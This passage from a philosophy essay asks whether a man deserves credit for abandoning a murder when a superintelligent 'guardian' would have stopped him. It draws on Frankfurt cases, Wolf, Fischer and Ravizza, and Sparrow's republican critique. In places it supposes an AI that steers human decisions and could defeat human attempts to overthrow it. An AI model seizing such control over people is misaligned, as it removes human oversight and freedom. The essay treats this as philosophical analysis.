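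However, the claim seems too strong. Suppose a nurse gives a patient his medicine, and a colleague would have given it five minutes later if the nurse had forgotten. If responsibility requires making a difference to the outcome, the nurse is not responsible for the patient getting his medicine, because he would have got it anyway. And the more backups a hospital has, the less credit its staff deserve. Harris could reply that the colleague might also have forgotten, so the nurse made the patient safer. But then credit under a guardian would depend on the guardian's error rate. If it missed one poisoning in a thousand, Oskar's restraint would make one thousandth of the difference that Emil's makes. It is hard to believe that Oskar would deserve more praise if the guardian made more mistakes.

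### Responsibility as having a strategy

Some computer scientists define responsibility in nearly the way Harris needs. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) represents a group decision as a tree. At each branching point, the agents' combined actions determine the next branch, and each end point has one of two outcomes. An agent is responsible for the actual outcome if, at some point along the path taken, they had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome whatever everyone else did. Naumov and Tao cite five earlier works in artificial intelligence that use this interpretation of "could have done otherwise".

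They describe their definition as a formal version of "Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities" and quote his 1969 paper. But Frankfurt stated the principle there to argue that it is false. The mistake does not affect their theorems, though it may mislead readers into thinking that Frankfurt would accept the definition.

Naumov and Tao's main example is the launch of nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. But suppose an enemy attacks and the president does not authorise a retaliatory strike. The president could not have guaranteed a strike, because either officer might have refused to turn a key. The officers could not have guaranteed one either. So nobody is responsible for the fact that there was no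 strike, and they call this a responsibility gap.

Oskar's case has the same structure. First he either gives up the poisoning or goes ahead, and if he goes ahead, the guardian either blocks him or lets him continue. Suppose he gives it up. He could not have guaranteed his rival's death, because the guardian could have blocked him. The guardian could not have guaranteed it either (assuming it cannot kill people itself), because Oskar could give up. So by this definition nobody is responsible for the rival's survival. If Oskar had gone ahead and the guardian had blocked him, the guardian would have been responsible, because it could have let him continue. If the guardian has no such choice and always blocks murders, nobody is ever responsible for the rival's survival, because nobody has a strategy that could prevent it.

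Naumov and Tao prove that a decision process has no responsibility gaps if and only if every path through it passes a point at which some agent is a "dictator", meaning that this agent can secure either outcome alone. Emil is a dictator when he decides whether to kill his rival, so he is responsible for sparing him. Oskar is not a dictator, and he is not responsible for sparing his rival. If the guardian could kill the rival as easily as protect him, it would be a dictator from the start, and the definition would make it responsible for the rival's survival even if it did nothing, while Oskar would still not be responsible.

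These results depend on how the end points are labelled. Suppose the two possible outcomes are that Oskar gives up the plan on his own and that he does not. He can guarantee the second by going ahead, so the same definition makes him responsible for the first, even though the tree, the moves and the guardian are unchanged. The mathematics does not determine which pair of outcomes is relevant to moral credit, and defenders of the flicker of freedom argue for this pair.

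### The flicker of freedom

A flicker of freedom is a small alternative like the one Frankfurt conceded to Jones, who could have made Black step in. Lockie's *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (2014) illustrates the idea with a woman who shoots someone while an intervener stands ready to make her do it. She could have begun to decide against the shooting, in which case the intervener would have taken over and responsibility for the death would have passed from her to someone else.

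Lockie relates this to a distinction in moral theory between the good, which concerns how things turn out, and the right, which concerns what people do. The victim dies in either case, but the woman murders him in only one, so there is no alternative at the level of outcomes but a very large one at the level of action. He thinks responsibility belongs to the level of action. The same is true of credit, which people earn for what they do. Oskar's rival lives in either case, but Oskar spares him in only one.

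On Capes's version, which he calls the fine-grained response, Jones is blameworthy for deciding *on his own* to break his promise, which he could have avoided, but not for deciding to break it, which he could not. Capes thinks this removes the conflict between Widerker and McKenna, because Widerker is right that nobody can blame Jones for what he could not help, and McKenna is right that Jones has done something blameworthy. In *Moral Responsibility and the Flicker of Freedom*, his book-length defence of the flicker, Capes argues that Frankfurt cases confirm the principle they were meant to refute. He also allows that Jones may deserve just as much blame as in an ordinary case, though not for exactly the same things.

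If this holds for praise, Oskar can earn as much credit as Emil, though Emil earns it for giving up the poisoning and Oskar earns it for giving it up on his own. Persson and Savulescu reach nearly the same conclusion by rejecting the principle that Capes defends.

Several philosophers who are sympathetic to the view that responsibility requires alternatives find the distinction contrived. Robert Kane complains that the response "artificially separates" blame for doing something from blame for doing it on one's own, and Michael Otsuka suspects that it requires "too fine a distinction". Capes replies that the W-defence gives a reason for the distinction. It was reasonable to expect Jones not to decide on his own to break the promise, but unreasonable to expect him not to decide to break it at all.

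That reply does not carry over directly to Oskar, because the argument uses reasonable expectation as a test for blame. A similar test for praise might be that people deserve credit only for what the circumstances did not already guarantee. The guardian guaranteed that the rival would live, but not that Oskar would give up the plan without help. The test would therefore give a principled reason to credit him for that but not for the rival's survival. It still needs its own defence. The case for it is weaker than the case for the test about blame, since the nurse with the reliable colleague seems to deserve credit for giving the medicine, and not just for giving it unprompted.

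### Whether a flicker is enough

Fischer has the best-known objection to the flicker. He grants that defenders may find some alternative in every Frankfurt case, but he denies that it is *robust*, meaning significant enough to help explain why the person is responsible. The alternative might be a different twitch of Jones's face in Frankfurt's story, or a blush in Lockie's example. A blush is not something a person does, and nobody would normally cite it to explain why they hold someone responsible. If Jones had been unable to blush, he would have made the same decision for the same reasons, so it would be odd if he were responsible only when he could blush.

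Michael Robinson, whom Capes lists among defenders of the flicker, argues that the robust alternative is an omission: Jones could have *omitted* to decide on his own to break the promise. The twitch or blush is only the sign by which Black would have learned of the omission. People are often responsible for omissions, as a lifeguard is when he watches a swimmer drown, and an omission does not require a separate decision to omit. So it is no objection to Robinson's account that Jones never decided to bring Black in.

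The omission is easier to take seriously in Oskar's case than in Jones's. Jones would have avoided a wrong if he had not decided on his own to break the promise. But if Oskar had not given up the poisoning on his own, he would have been about to choose a serious wrong, and someone who learned of this would think less of him. That failure seems significant enough to help explain why he deserves credit for avoiding it.

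Fischer's side can still reply that Oskar knew nothing of the guardian and was thinking about his rival's family, not trying to act "on his own". An alternative he had never heard of may therefore seem unable to explain his responsibility. But even without knowing about the guardian, Oskar understood that he was choosing between giving up the plan and carrying on with it, and that carrying on would be wrong, though he was mistaken about how far he would get.

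Widerker himself eventually rejected the principle of alternate possibilities, though he remained a libertarian. According to Lockie, one of Widerker's examples involves a man called Jones, who has promised to visit his uncle in hospital before a critical operation. On the way Jones meets Mary, a former girlfriend who is in town for a couple of hours, and has to choose between them. Soon after he begins to deliberate, a change in his brain removes something he would need to decide to visit his uncle. He doesn't notice, and his deliberation continues as before. He decides to spend the afternoon with Mary. Nobody is waiting to intervene, so Jones could not have triggered an intervention, and Widerker concludes that he is blameworthy without having had a robust alternative.

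Lockie finds a flicker even here. Jones could have deliberated in favour of visiting his uncle until his brain stopped him. He would then have done all he could to keep his promise, and nobody could have blamed him for failing. Lockie builds on Carlos Moya's idea that what matters is whether someone did everything they could. The same reasoning applies to credit if a guardian disabled Oskar's capacity to decide on murder instead of watching him. Oskar could still have gone as far towards the decision as his brain allowed, and he would have lost his claim to praise by doing so.

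Moya (2011), in *On the Very Idea of a Robust Alternative*, defends the principle for blameworthy actions by giving a new account of what makes an alternative robust, but expressly leaves aside whether it also holds for praiseworthy ones. Widerker's question and Capes's premises are also about blame, so applying this work to Oskar's credit means extending it in a way that none of the three has defended.

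### Being the author of the act

Pugh describes another position for people who agree with Harris that responsibility requires an alternative, but who doubt that the alternative has to be a different outcome. They can hold that a person needs control only over whether they themselves, rather than something like the God Machine, are the author of the act. He calls this *internal-state* responsibility. (He notes that a more fundamental critic could reject the need for alternatives altogether and appeal to guidance control.)

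This is close to the fine-grained response, but it gives Oskar credit for more. Capes treats acting on one's own as part of what a person is responsible for. The position Pugh describes treats control over authorship as a condition of responsibility for the act itself. Oskar meets that condition, so he can earn credit for giving up the poisoning, and not merely for doing so on his own. This avoids Kane's complaint, since it does not split one deed into two objects of praise. It also gives a better account of the nurse, who could have left the job to her colleague and is responsible for giving the medicine because she gave it herself.

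### The three designs compared

The designs differ in which parts of Oskar's conduct he could have avoided. The table lists those parts for the case where he gave up the poisoning and the guardian stayed idle.

| What Oskar might earn credit for | Design A: stops the decision | Design B: reverses the decision | Design C: blocks the act or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| His rival's survival | Unavoidable | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
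| Not attempting the poisoning | Unavoidable | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
| Not deciding on the poisoning | Unavoidable | Avoidable, for an instant | Avoidable |
| Giving up the plan on his own | Avoidable, but only by being steered | Avoidable | Avoidable |

For Harris, the first row matters most, so the three designs look much the same. Pugh draws a related conclusion about Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. After aversion therapy, the violent Alex becomes nauseous whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone, and he cannot carry it out. Pugh thinks this restricts what Alex can do but not what he can choose, which makes it similar to design C. He compares it with an imaginary treatment that, much like design A, would alter Alex's feelings so that he never decided on violence. Because Harris ties the value of choosing to the power to act on the choice, Pugh thinks Harris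 must find the two treatments equally objectionable.

Even so, Harris could allow Oskar some credit under design C. If Oskar can buy the poison and put it in the tea, his choice makes a difference to an external state (whether the tea is poisoned), but not to whether his rival survives. Harris would have to say whether this difference is robust enough for responsibility. If it is, Oskar can earn credit for keeping the poison out of the tea, but not for keeping his rival alive.

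Other defenders of the strict view may care about deeds rather than outcomes, and their verdicts depend on the design. Under design C, Oskar can earn credit for not attempting murder. Under design B, he can earn credit for not deciding on murder, since even a decision that vanished at once would have been a serious wrong. Under design A, he can earn credit for neither. The strict view therefore threatens his credit most under design A, which most resembles Black.

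Fischer's objection is also strongest under design A. Under designs B and C, Oskar's alternative is a full decision to kill someone, which is nothing like a twitch, and under design C it also includes everything he might do to carry out that decision. Under design A, his alternative ends before he decides, and how much it amounts to depends on when the guardian steps in. If the guardian acts on an early sign that Oskar cannot control, defenders of the flicker have to rely on Robinson's omission. If it waits until he is about to decide, he would first have had to let himself get that far, which is partly his own doing. A further difficulty is how early the guardian would have to act and whether it could know enough by then.

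Internal-state responsibility gives Oskar credit under all three designs, since he could always have failed to restrain himself. Under designs A and B, the guardian would then have restrained him. Under design C, the guardian might instead have let him stir in the poison and made it harmless, in which case he would have attempted murder.

The ability to do otherwise also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about threats, mental disorders and hypnotic suggestions, which range from mild to overwhelming. Oskar's change of heart is the same under all three designs, and it would be strange to admire him less because an idle machine would have acted on Monday rather than on Friday. Yet if credit varied with the ability to do otherwise, he would earn a little under design A, more under B and most under C. Defenders of the flicker can avoid this result by extending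 to praise what Capes says about blame, so that the design affects what Oskar gets credit for, but not how much he gets.

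## The view that praise needs no alternative although blame does

Susan Wolf (1980) argued in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible for it even if they could not have done otherwise, whereas someone who does wrong is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. On this view, Jones escapes blame because he could not help deciding to break his promise, but Oskar can still earn credit for giving up the poisoning.

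### One ability behind both verdicts

Wolf developed the idea in her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*, which Fischer and Ravizza (1992) reviewed in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*. Her main example of praise is a woman who sees a boy drowning in the sea and jumps in without stopping to think. The woman could not have stood by, because she understands the situation too well and cares too much. Wolf thinks the woman still deserves praise. But if kleptomania or a deprived childhood has left a man unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, Wolf thinks he does not deserve blame for the wrong he does.

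This asymmetry follows from Wolf's single condition for responsibility, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. The rescuer shows that she has this ability by using it, so she deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise. A thief did not use it, so he is to blame only if he had it, in which case he could have done otherwise.

Wolf also explains why her condition for responsibility does not include the ability to do *wrong*. Suppose two people can both act on good reasons, and one of them can also act against every good reason. She cannot see why this extra ability would make that person more responsible, and in extreme cases such as extraordinary evil, it may be a sign of insanity.

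Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf about praise but not about blame. In their case "Villain", Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him do it if he wavered, but Joe never wavers. Joe seems fully blameworthy, though he could not have done otherwise. Wolf sometimes makes the narrower claim that people don't deserve blame if their own psychology determines that they will act badly, and Max's device is not part of Joe's psychology. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the story so that Max implants an irresistible desire to push the child, which would take effect only if Joe began to think of holding back, and Joe still seems blameworthy.

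"Villain" is a strong objection to Wolf's view of blame, but not to praising Oskar. In its companion case, "Hero", Martha rescues a drowning child. If she had considered not doing so, overwhelming guilt would have forced her into the water. Fischer and Ravizza think she deserves praise, as Wolf does. So people can praise Oskar whether they accept Widerker's argument about Jones and follow Wolf, or reject it and follow Fischer and Ravizza.

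### Why the view suits a guardian

Wolf's view fits a guardian better than it fits Black. For Wolf, a person is able to do something if they have the necessary capacities and nothing prevents them from using them. When Black wants Jones to break a promise, he takes away Jones's ability to do the right thing, whereas a guardian takes away only the ability to do grave wrongs. Oskar can still see that his rival's life matters and act on that, which is all that Wolf requires for credit.

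Like Widerker's question, her claim about blame causes little trouble under a guardian. A guardian never prevents anyone from doing right, so it never gives a wrongdoer the excuse that Black gives Jones.

The view needs a limit, because otherwise it would also praise the would-be murderer whom the God Machine has stopped. He refrains from killing, and it seems to him that he does so because killing is horrible. Fischer and Ravizza describe a version of "Hero" in which another woman switches on a device that makes Martha rescue the child, and they think Martha then deserves no praise. They add that Wolf can accept this, because she need only say that *some* people who could not help doing right deserve praise. She would have to say that people deserve praise only if the right reasons move them through their own ability to respond to those reasons. Oskar meets that requirement, but the would-be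 murderer does not.

### Nelkin's defence and the charge that it is unmotivated

The philosopher Dana Nelkin defended a similar view in a 2011 book, which Rosell (2014) reviewed in *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin*. One of her arguments is that blame can harm people, so it seems fair to require that they had an opportunity to avoid it. But nobody complains that they had no opportunity to avoid praise by not acting well.

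A man who could not help failing, however, may resent the praise given to a woman who could not help succeeding. Nelkin accepts that this may be unfair, but says the unfairness lies in how abilities are distributed and also affects theories that require an alternative for praise.

Her other argument relies on "ought implies can":

1. If someone is blameworthy for an act, they ought not to have done it.
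2. If they ought not to have done it, they could have refrained.
3. So if someone is blameworthy for an act, they could have refrained from it.

Nelkin finds no equally natural argument that praise requires an alternative. If someone did what they ought to have done, the principle that "ought" implies "can" requires only that they could do it, and their doing it shows that they could. Persson and Savulescu made the same point against Harris when they said that an obligation to stay in a room requires only the ability to stay.

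Rosell thinks that the resulting asymmetry is unmotivated. He says that giving a student an A she does not deserve is as unfair as giving her an undeserved F. He argues that Nelkin can take praise less seriously than blame, perhaps because it is harmless, but then praise may have little to do with desert. Or she can take both equally seriously and accept that people deserve praise for things partly beyond their control, but then he sees no reason to deny the same about blame. He suspects that we treat the two differently in everyday life because of practical constraints and good manners.

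The first half of the dilemma damages the argument from fairness. *Praise and Blame*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people praise buildings and loyal pets, which they could not blame. If moral credit were like this kind of praise, it would be easy to keep under a guardian but not worth much. Nelkin herself doubts the argument from fairness, because whether someone is blameworthy is a separate question from whether others should punish them.

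But Rosell's comparison with marks does not show that praise needs an alternative. Everyone agrees that an undeserved A is unfair. The dispute is about whether a student who could not have done badly deserves her A. A student who knows the subject too well to fail clearly deserves hers. If she takes the exam on a computer that would have corrected any wrong answer, but she makes no mistakes, she has still shown that she knows the subject, although an examiner who sees only the finished paper could not tell.

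Wolf can answer the second half of the dilemma by appealing to the single condition behind her view, that the person could act on good reasons. Luck affects praise and blame alike, since nobody chooses which abilities they start with. She applies the same condition to both, and a person who has just acted on good reasons has shown that they meet it. This seems to me a sufficient reason for the asymmetry, provided that the ability to act well is what responsibility requires. It won't persuade anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open choice between good and bad.

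### A being too good to do wrong

If praise does not require the ability to do anything worse, then even a being that could never do wrong might deserve it. Philosophers of religion have debated whether this is true of God as traditionally conceived. In *The Puzzle of Prayers of Thanksgiving and Praise*, Howard-Snyder (2008) argues that a God who is perfectly good by nature deserves neither thanks nor praise for what he does.

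Howard-Snyder's argument has two premises. The first is that a God who is perfect by nature cannot do anything worse than what he does. Howard-Snyder supports this with the philosopher William Rowe's view that a being who knowingly does less good than it could is not the best possible being. The second premise is that if God cannot do anything worse, he deserves no thanks or praise for what he does.

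One objection is that a good character does not make anyone *unable* to do wrong. Howard-Snyder imagines a former Special Forces soldier whose neighbour's son torments him every day. The soldier is so gentle that he would never hurt the boy, but he has the strength and skill to throttle him. Howard-Snyder replies that the objection confuses strength with ability. If steel cords held the soldier down, he would be unable to hurt the boy however strong he was, and a character that rules out violence makes him just as unable.

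Even if a person's character removes the ability to act otherwise, the person may still deserve credit for the act. Howard-Snyder thinks the person deserves credit only if they had some say in what made the act inevitable. He imagines a woman, Bonnie, who comes into existence by pure chance with a nature that guarantees she always does what she sees to be best, and he denies that her good deeds are to her credit. He does give credit to a man who can no longer bring himself to spend Saturday morning on anything but charity work, provided that the man made himself that way through years of choices he could have refused, which God never had the chance to do.

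Howard-Snyder assumes that determinism would rule out credit, and he says a reader who gives up this assumption can go on thanking God. Wolf gives it up. On her view, God and Bonnie can deserve praise because they do the best thing for the best reasons. That seems right about Bonnie. If she pulls a child out of the sea because she sees that the child's life matters, it is hard to believe the parents would be mistaken in thanking her.

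Being unable to fail because of a machine may differ from being unable to fail because of one's own goodness. The goodness of Wolf's rescuer both moves her to act and makes her act inevitable. We admire her partly because she could not have stood by, since this shows how much she cares. A guardian makes Oskar's restraint inevitable without motivating it, so his inability to kill his rival reveals nothing about him. Nobody should admire him for that inability, and the rescuer's case alone cannot show that it leaves his credit for restraint intact. "Hero" is closer, because Martha's guilt would have forced her to act but never did. Wolf's view therefore needs Frankfurt's point that an unused backup does not explain what a person does. Wolf adds a reason to think that Oskar has lost nothing relevant to praise.

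Oskar has a stronger claim to credit than God, even by Howard-Snyder's standard. The guardian guarantees that he will not kill his rival, but not that he will give up the plan on his own. He could have gone on plotting until it stopped him, which would have been worse. So unless something else made his change of heart inevitable, Howard-Snyder has no reason to deny him credit for it.

Howard-Snyder's standard also favours people who volunteer for a guardian. He allows that a man who hired a neurosurgeon to make his own good conduct inevitable might deserve credit for his good deeds, if he could have decided not to. In Savulescu and Persson's story, children could grow up connected to the machine and choose as adults whether to stay connected. Those who stayed would have had a say in what kept them from murder, unlike people connected against their will. But their credit would be like that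 of a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party, who deserves praise for handing over the keys but not again each time he fails to drive home drunk.

### Sharks, gunmen and not doing something

A guardian mostly guarantees that people do *not* do certain things, such as murder or torture, and the conditions for responsibility may be different for omissions. Fischer and Ravizza raised this possibility with a case they call "Sharks", which they discuss at length in *Responsibility for Omissions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. John is walking along a beach and sees a child drowning. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered. He does not know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child.

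John is responsible for not trying, and he has behaved badly. But he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, since he could not have succeeded. Together with "Hero", this suggests that responsibility for an act does not require an alternative, but responsibility for an omission does.

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) describes a petty criminal who sees an old man with a full wallet sitting in a car with a flat tyre. The criminal is tempted to rob the man but decides against it. He doesn't know that the Mafia has hidden drugs in the car, and that gunmen would have shot him if he had threatened the man. Fischer thinks the criminal is not responsible for failing to rob the man, though he may be responsible for deciding not to. If Fischer is right, Oskar may be responsible for deciding against murder but not for the fact that he did not kill anyone.

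Frankfurt replied to Fischer and Ravizza in 1994. He agreed that John is not responsible in "Sharks", but denied that this is because John was unable to save the child. In Frankfurt's own version there are no sharks, but if John had begun to think of helping, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought out of his mind. John still could not have saved the child, yet he now seems responsible for failing to. This version, which later writers call "Sloth", has the same structure as "Hero", so Frankfurt concluded that acts and omissions are alike. He also described a man, Stanley, who is alone in a room and deliberately keeps still for five minutes while someone stands ready to prevent him from moving. Frankfurt held that Stanley is responsible for the fact that nothing moved in the room.

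It would be strange if acts and omissions had very different rules, because some omissions are acts. The philosopher Cyr gives the example of a child playing hide-and-seek who refrains from moving by holding still. Similarly, Oskar may pour the poison down the sink and thereby refrain from poisoning his rival.

Fischer later accepted Frankfurt's conclusion and tried to explain why "Sharks" still seems different. He extended guidance control to omissions by adding a second stage. The person's deliberation must be able to respond to reasons, as before, and what happens in the outside world must also depend on how the person moves. To test this, we imagine the person moving differently and leave out any intervention that did not actually occur. The child would then have lived in "Sloth", so John is responsible there, but would still have drowned in "Sharks", so he is not responsible in that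 case.

Under designs A and B, Oskar is like John in "Sloth", because the guardian would have intervened in his decision and nothing blocks the poisoned tea from reaching his rival. So he is responsible for not killing his rival. Design C resembles the case of the gunmen, since the guardian would let Oskar try and then stop him. If Fischer is right about the criminal, Oskar is responsible under C only for not trying and for deciding not to. He would then lose responsibility for not killing under the guardian that leaves him the most freedom and keep it under the one that leaves him the least, which is the reverse of what the strict view implies.

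Randolph Clarke also doubts that acts and omissions have the same requirements, but he sets a different condition for omissions. He holds that people are responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. Under design B, the guardian would have erased Oskar's intention as soon as he formed it, so on Clarke's view Oskar is excused under B as well as C.

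### Swenson's argument against Frankfurt

Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, thinks that all such lines are arbitrary and that this is a problem for Frankfurt. He connects "Sharks" to "Hero" through a series of small changes:

- **Sharks.** The sharks are loose in the water, and John does not try to save the child.
- **Penned-in Sharks.** The sharks are in a pen, but a hidden observer would release them if John jumped in.
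- **Sloth.** There are no sharks. If John seriously considered helping, the observer would give him an irresistible urge not to.
- **Hero.** John saves the child. If he had seriously considered not doing so, a benevolent observer would have given him an irresistible urge to save the child.

John is not responsible for the child's fate in "Sharks". Swenson finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that John is not responsible for saving the child in "Hero" either. Almost everyone thinks the sharks matter to John's responsibility, even though they make the child's fate inevitable without bringing it about. This conflicts with the claim by Frankfurt's defenders that such factors are irrelevant to responsibility.

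Fischer and Ravizza would stop the series at "Penned-in Sharks", where they hold John responsible because the observer's release of the sharks is an intervention that never occurred. Swenson objects that the attack by the loose sharks never occurred either. Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, proposes that only a rational agent can be the counterfactual intervener, which would distinguish the observer from the sharks. Swenson answers with a version of "Sloth" in which an unsuspected phobia replaces the observer, and John seems just as responsible.

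Byrd's proposal has an even stranger result for a guardian. Oskar could be responsible for not killing his rival if the superintelligence counts as a rational agent, but not if it is only an elaborate tripwire, even though he would have thought and done exactly the same things in both cases. Frankfurt, who allowed that a machine could replace Black, would have seen no difference between the two cases.

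Swenson admits that someone convinced by Frankfurt could run the argument in the other direction and conclude that John *is* responsible in "Sharks". He resists this because he finds "Sharks" more realistic than Frankfurt's case and is somewhat more confident in his judgment about it. Considering Widerker's question also makes him less sure that Frankfurt's Jones is responsible, and he knows of nothing that similarly weakens his view of "Sharks". Finally, many people find the principle of alternate possibilities plausible in itself.

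A parallel series of cases would start with the gunmen around the Mercedes and go through designs C and B to design A. If the criminal is not responsible for not robbing the old man, and no step in the series makes a difference to responsibility, then Oskar is not responsible for not killing his rival under any of the designs.

Wolf's asymmetry offers a reply that Swenson does not examine. John does wrong in the first three of Swenson's cases and does right in "Hero". On Wolf's view, John's inability to save the child excuses him in the first three, while in "Hero" he can earn praise because he acts well for good reasons. The last step therefore fails for a reason unrelated to acts and omissions. But Wolf must then excuse John in "Sloth", where many people blame him, just as she must excuse Joe in "Villain".

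The series about Oskar has no such break, because everyone in it refrains from a wrong. Wolf would have to reject its starting point and say that the criminal is responsible for not robbing the old man, if he held back out of pity. This is much easier to accept than blaming John in "Sharks". It seems unfair to hold John responsible for a death he could not have prevented, but nobody suffers if the criminal gets credit for leaving the old man alone. Widerker's question, which made Swenson less sure about Jones, does not help here either, since there is nothing the criminal should have done instead.

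Someone could accept every step of Swenson's argument and still hold that Oskar is responsible for changing his mind. In "Sharks" John remains responsible for deciding not to help, and the series concerns only whether he is responsible for what happened to the child. Swenson does hope that the argument will also weaken people's trust in Frankfurt's cases generally, including those about decisions.

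In practice, being responsible for not killing anyone earns little credit, even without a guardian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers allow that people can be responsible for behaviour that deserves neither praise nor blame. Not murdering anyone on an ordinary day is a plausible example. Garry Young doubts that abstaining from grave wrongs deserves praise at all. Any exception would be for people who were seriously tempted, as Emil and Oskar both were.

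## The view that being in the guardian's power undermines responsibility

Frankfurt, Harris and Wolf disagree about whether Oskar needed an alternative, but all three judge him by what he did and what he was able to do. Sparrow thinks it also matters who has power over him. Even if the guardian never changes Oskar's decisions, he makes them only because it lets him. On this view, Oskar is not free, and it may not be fitting to hold an unfree person responsible.

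### The kindly master

Pettit thinks freedom requires more than nobody actually stopping you from doing what you want. He considers a slave with a kindly master unfree, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master's good mood lasts. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces this idea to Rome, where the slave stood for a total lack of legally secured independence, however much latitude the master allowed.

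Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves see them. A master therefore dominates even if he is kind, because his kindness is up to him, while laws need not dominate citizens who can effectively contest them.

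Frankfurt's argument does not rebut this. He showed that Black's readiness to step in does not help to explain what Jones did, and the same is true of a kindly master's readiness and what his slave does. But Pettit is describing the slave's position, which includes the master's power even when the master does not use it.

### From the master to the machine

Savulescu and Persson argued that people who chose to act morally would lose no freedom under the God Machine, since it would never interfere with them. Sparrow replied in 2013 that the techniques the machine uses to stop a murder could control people's motives more generally. The machine is therefore in the master's position, and he concludes that it takes away people's freedom "altogether", not only their freedom to do wrong.

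Sparrow's 2013 paper is mostly about the people who would run such a technology. In 2023 he applied the argument to a superintelligence acting for itself. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked in 1970 that, if humans were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that people kept this way would still be pets, even if their owners were kind. It would also not be enough for a friendly superintelligence to ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer, because the last check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat the attempt.

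"Altogether" is stronger than Pettit's theory requires. Pettit says that on the modern version of the Roman idea, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom "in some measure", so the loss depends on how far the power reaches. A guardian of design A or B must be able to change what people decide, and it could use that ability on any decision. A guardian of design C might have only a sedative gas. It could still use the gas on people who had done nothing wrong, but it could not make them want anything.

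### From unfree to not responsible

So far the argument concerns liberty. To reach credit, Sparrow needs a link between the two, and he supplies one when he writes that freedom is "political not (just) metaphysical". To ask whether someone is acting freely, he says, is also to ask whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. That depends on whether their choices are really their own or reflect the will of another. Put together, his claims suggest this argument:

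1. People in the guardian's power are unfree, even if it never acts.
2. If people do not act freely, it is not appropriate to hold them responsible.
3. So it is not appropriate to hold people in the guardian's power responsible.

Sparrow does not draw this conclusion explicitly. He makes the remark about responsibility while discussing people whose motives someone has already manipulated, and he turns to the idle machine later. The order matters because "free" means different things in the two premises. In the first it describes a person's standing among others, and in the second it describes how a particular act came about. For example, a prisoner is not free in the first sense, but he can freely forgive his brother.

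Suppose Livia, a slave whose master never interferes with her, gives half her bread to a stranger who has been robbed. The stranger owes her thanks, and it would be outrageous to withhold them because her master could have stopped her.

A defender of Sparrow might say that the case is too easy, because Livia's master had no wish to force the gift on her, whereas the guardian would have forced Oskar's restraint. So suppose another slave insults Livia. She picks up a stick, sees he is frightened, and puts it down out of pity. Her master, watching from a window, would have stopped her if she had been about to strike. Some people will doubt that she deserves credit for sparing the man, but they should have the same doubt about a free woman whose strong neighbour was watching and would have stopped her, since she could not have struck him either. Their doubt is about the lack of alternatives,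 and Livia's slavery gives no further reason for it.

Without responsibility, people couldn't deserve blame either. Yet if Livia had stolen the stranger's bread, she would have done wrong, and having a master would be a poor excuse. The point matters more under a guardian, because its power extends to everyone at all times, while it prevents few acts. If domination alone removed responsibility, nobody under a guardian could deserve blame for cheating a business partner or praise for giving away a kidney, even though the guardian would have left both choices to them. The strict view that credit needs an alternative threatens only the credit for abstaining from grave wrongs, so Sparrow's argument, read this way, would rule out far more responsibility than Harris's.

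### What Sparrow could answer

Pettit's own theory of responsibility gives Sparrow some support. Pettit understands freedom as fitness to be held responsible and, according to a review of his book *A Theory of Freedom*, identifies this fitness with "discursive control". This requires both the ability to reason and a relational capacity to take part in discourse with others free of domination. That would explain why people hesitate to take a slave's compliments to his master at face value, since he may mean them but is in no position to say anything else.

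How this applies to a Frankfurt case depends on how much the relational capacity demands. It might demand only that a person can deal with *some* others on equal terms. Jones then has it, since Black doesn't stop him from arguing with his friends. Oskar has it too, since his rival, sister and neighbours have no special power over him, so he keeps his credit. Or it might demand that nobody dominates the person. Jones and Oskar then lack it, but so does Livia, and she could not deserve thanks for the bread, which makes this reading very hard to believe. Sparrow might take a middle position, that domination spoils only conduct directed at the powerful party, such as flattery of a master. Oskar would still keep his credit, because his restraint was directed at his rival.

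Sparrow also borrows an argument about where motives come from from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who contrasts education with biological manipulation. A teacher must be ready to justify what she teaches with reasons the pupil could dispute, and so treats the pupil as an equal, whereas someone who alters a brain directly treats its owner as an object. Sparrow holds that manipulation reduces freedom even when it changes the brain exactly as education would have, because freedom depends on how the change came about.

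That is a good reason to deny credit to the would-be murderer in the God Machine story. But Oskar's change of heart came from thinking about his rival's family, and nobody altered his brain. If the history of a motive decides whose it is, then by Sparrow's own test Oskar's motive is his own.

### The comparison with law

Harris had likewise compared living under the God Machine to selling or giving oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, because the machine restricts people's freedom only slightly. Laws in decent states also restrict freedom, and nobody calls their citizens slaves. They admit that the machine goes further than law, but think the badness of the gravest wrongs justifies that.

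This reply relies on how many choices the machine leaves open. But Sparrow's objection is about control, and Pettit's slave is controlled despite having plenty of choices, so the comparison does not answer it. Citizens can campaign against a law and vote out the people who made it. Harris had asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or even review the machine, and Persson and Savulescu's answer to him comes closer to what a republican would want.

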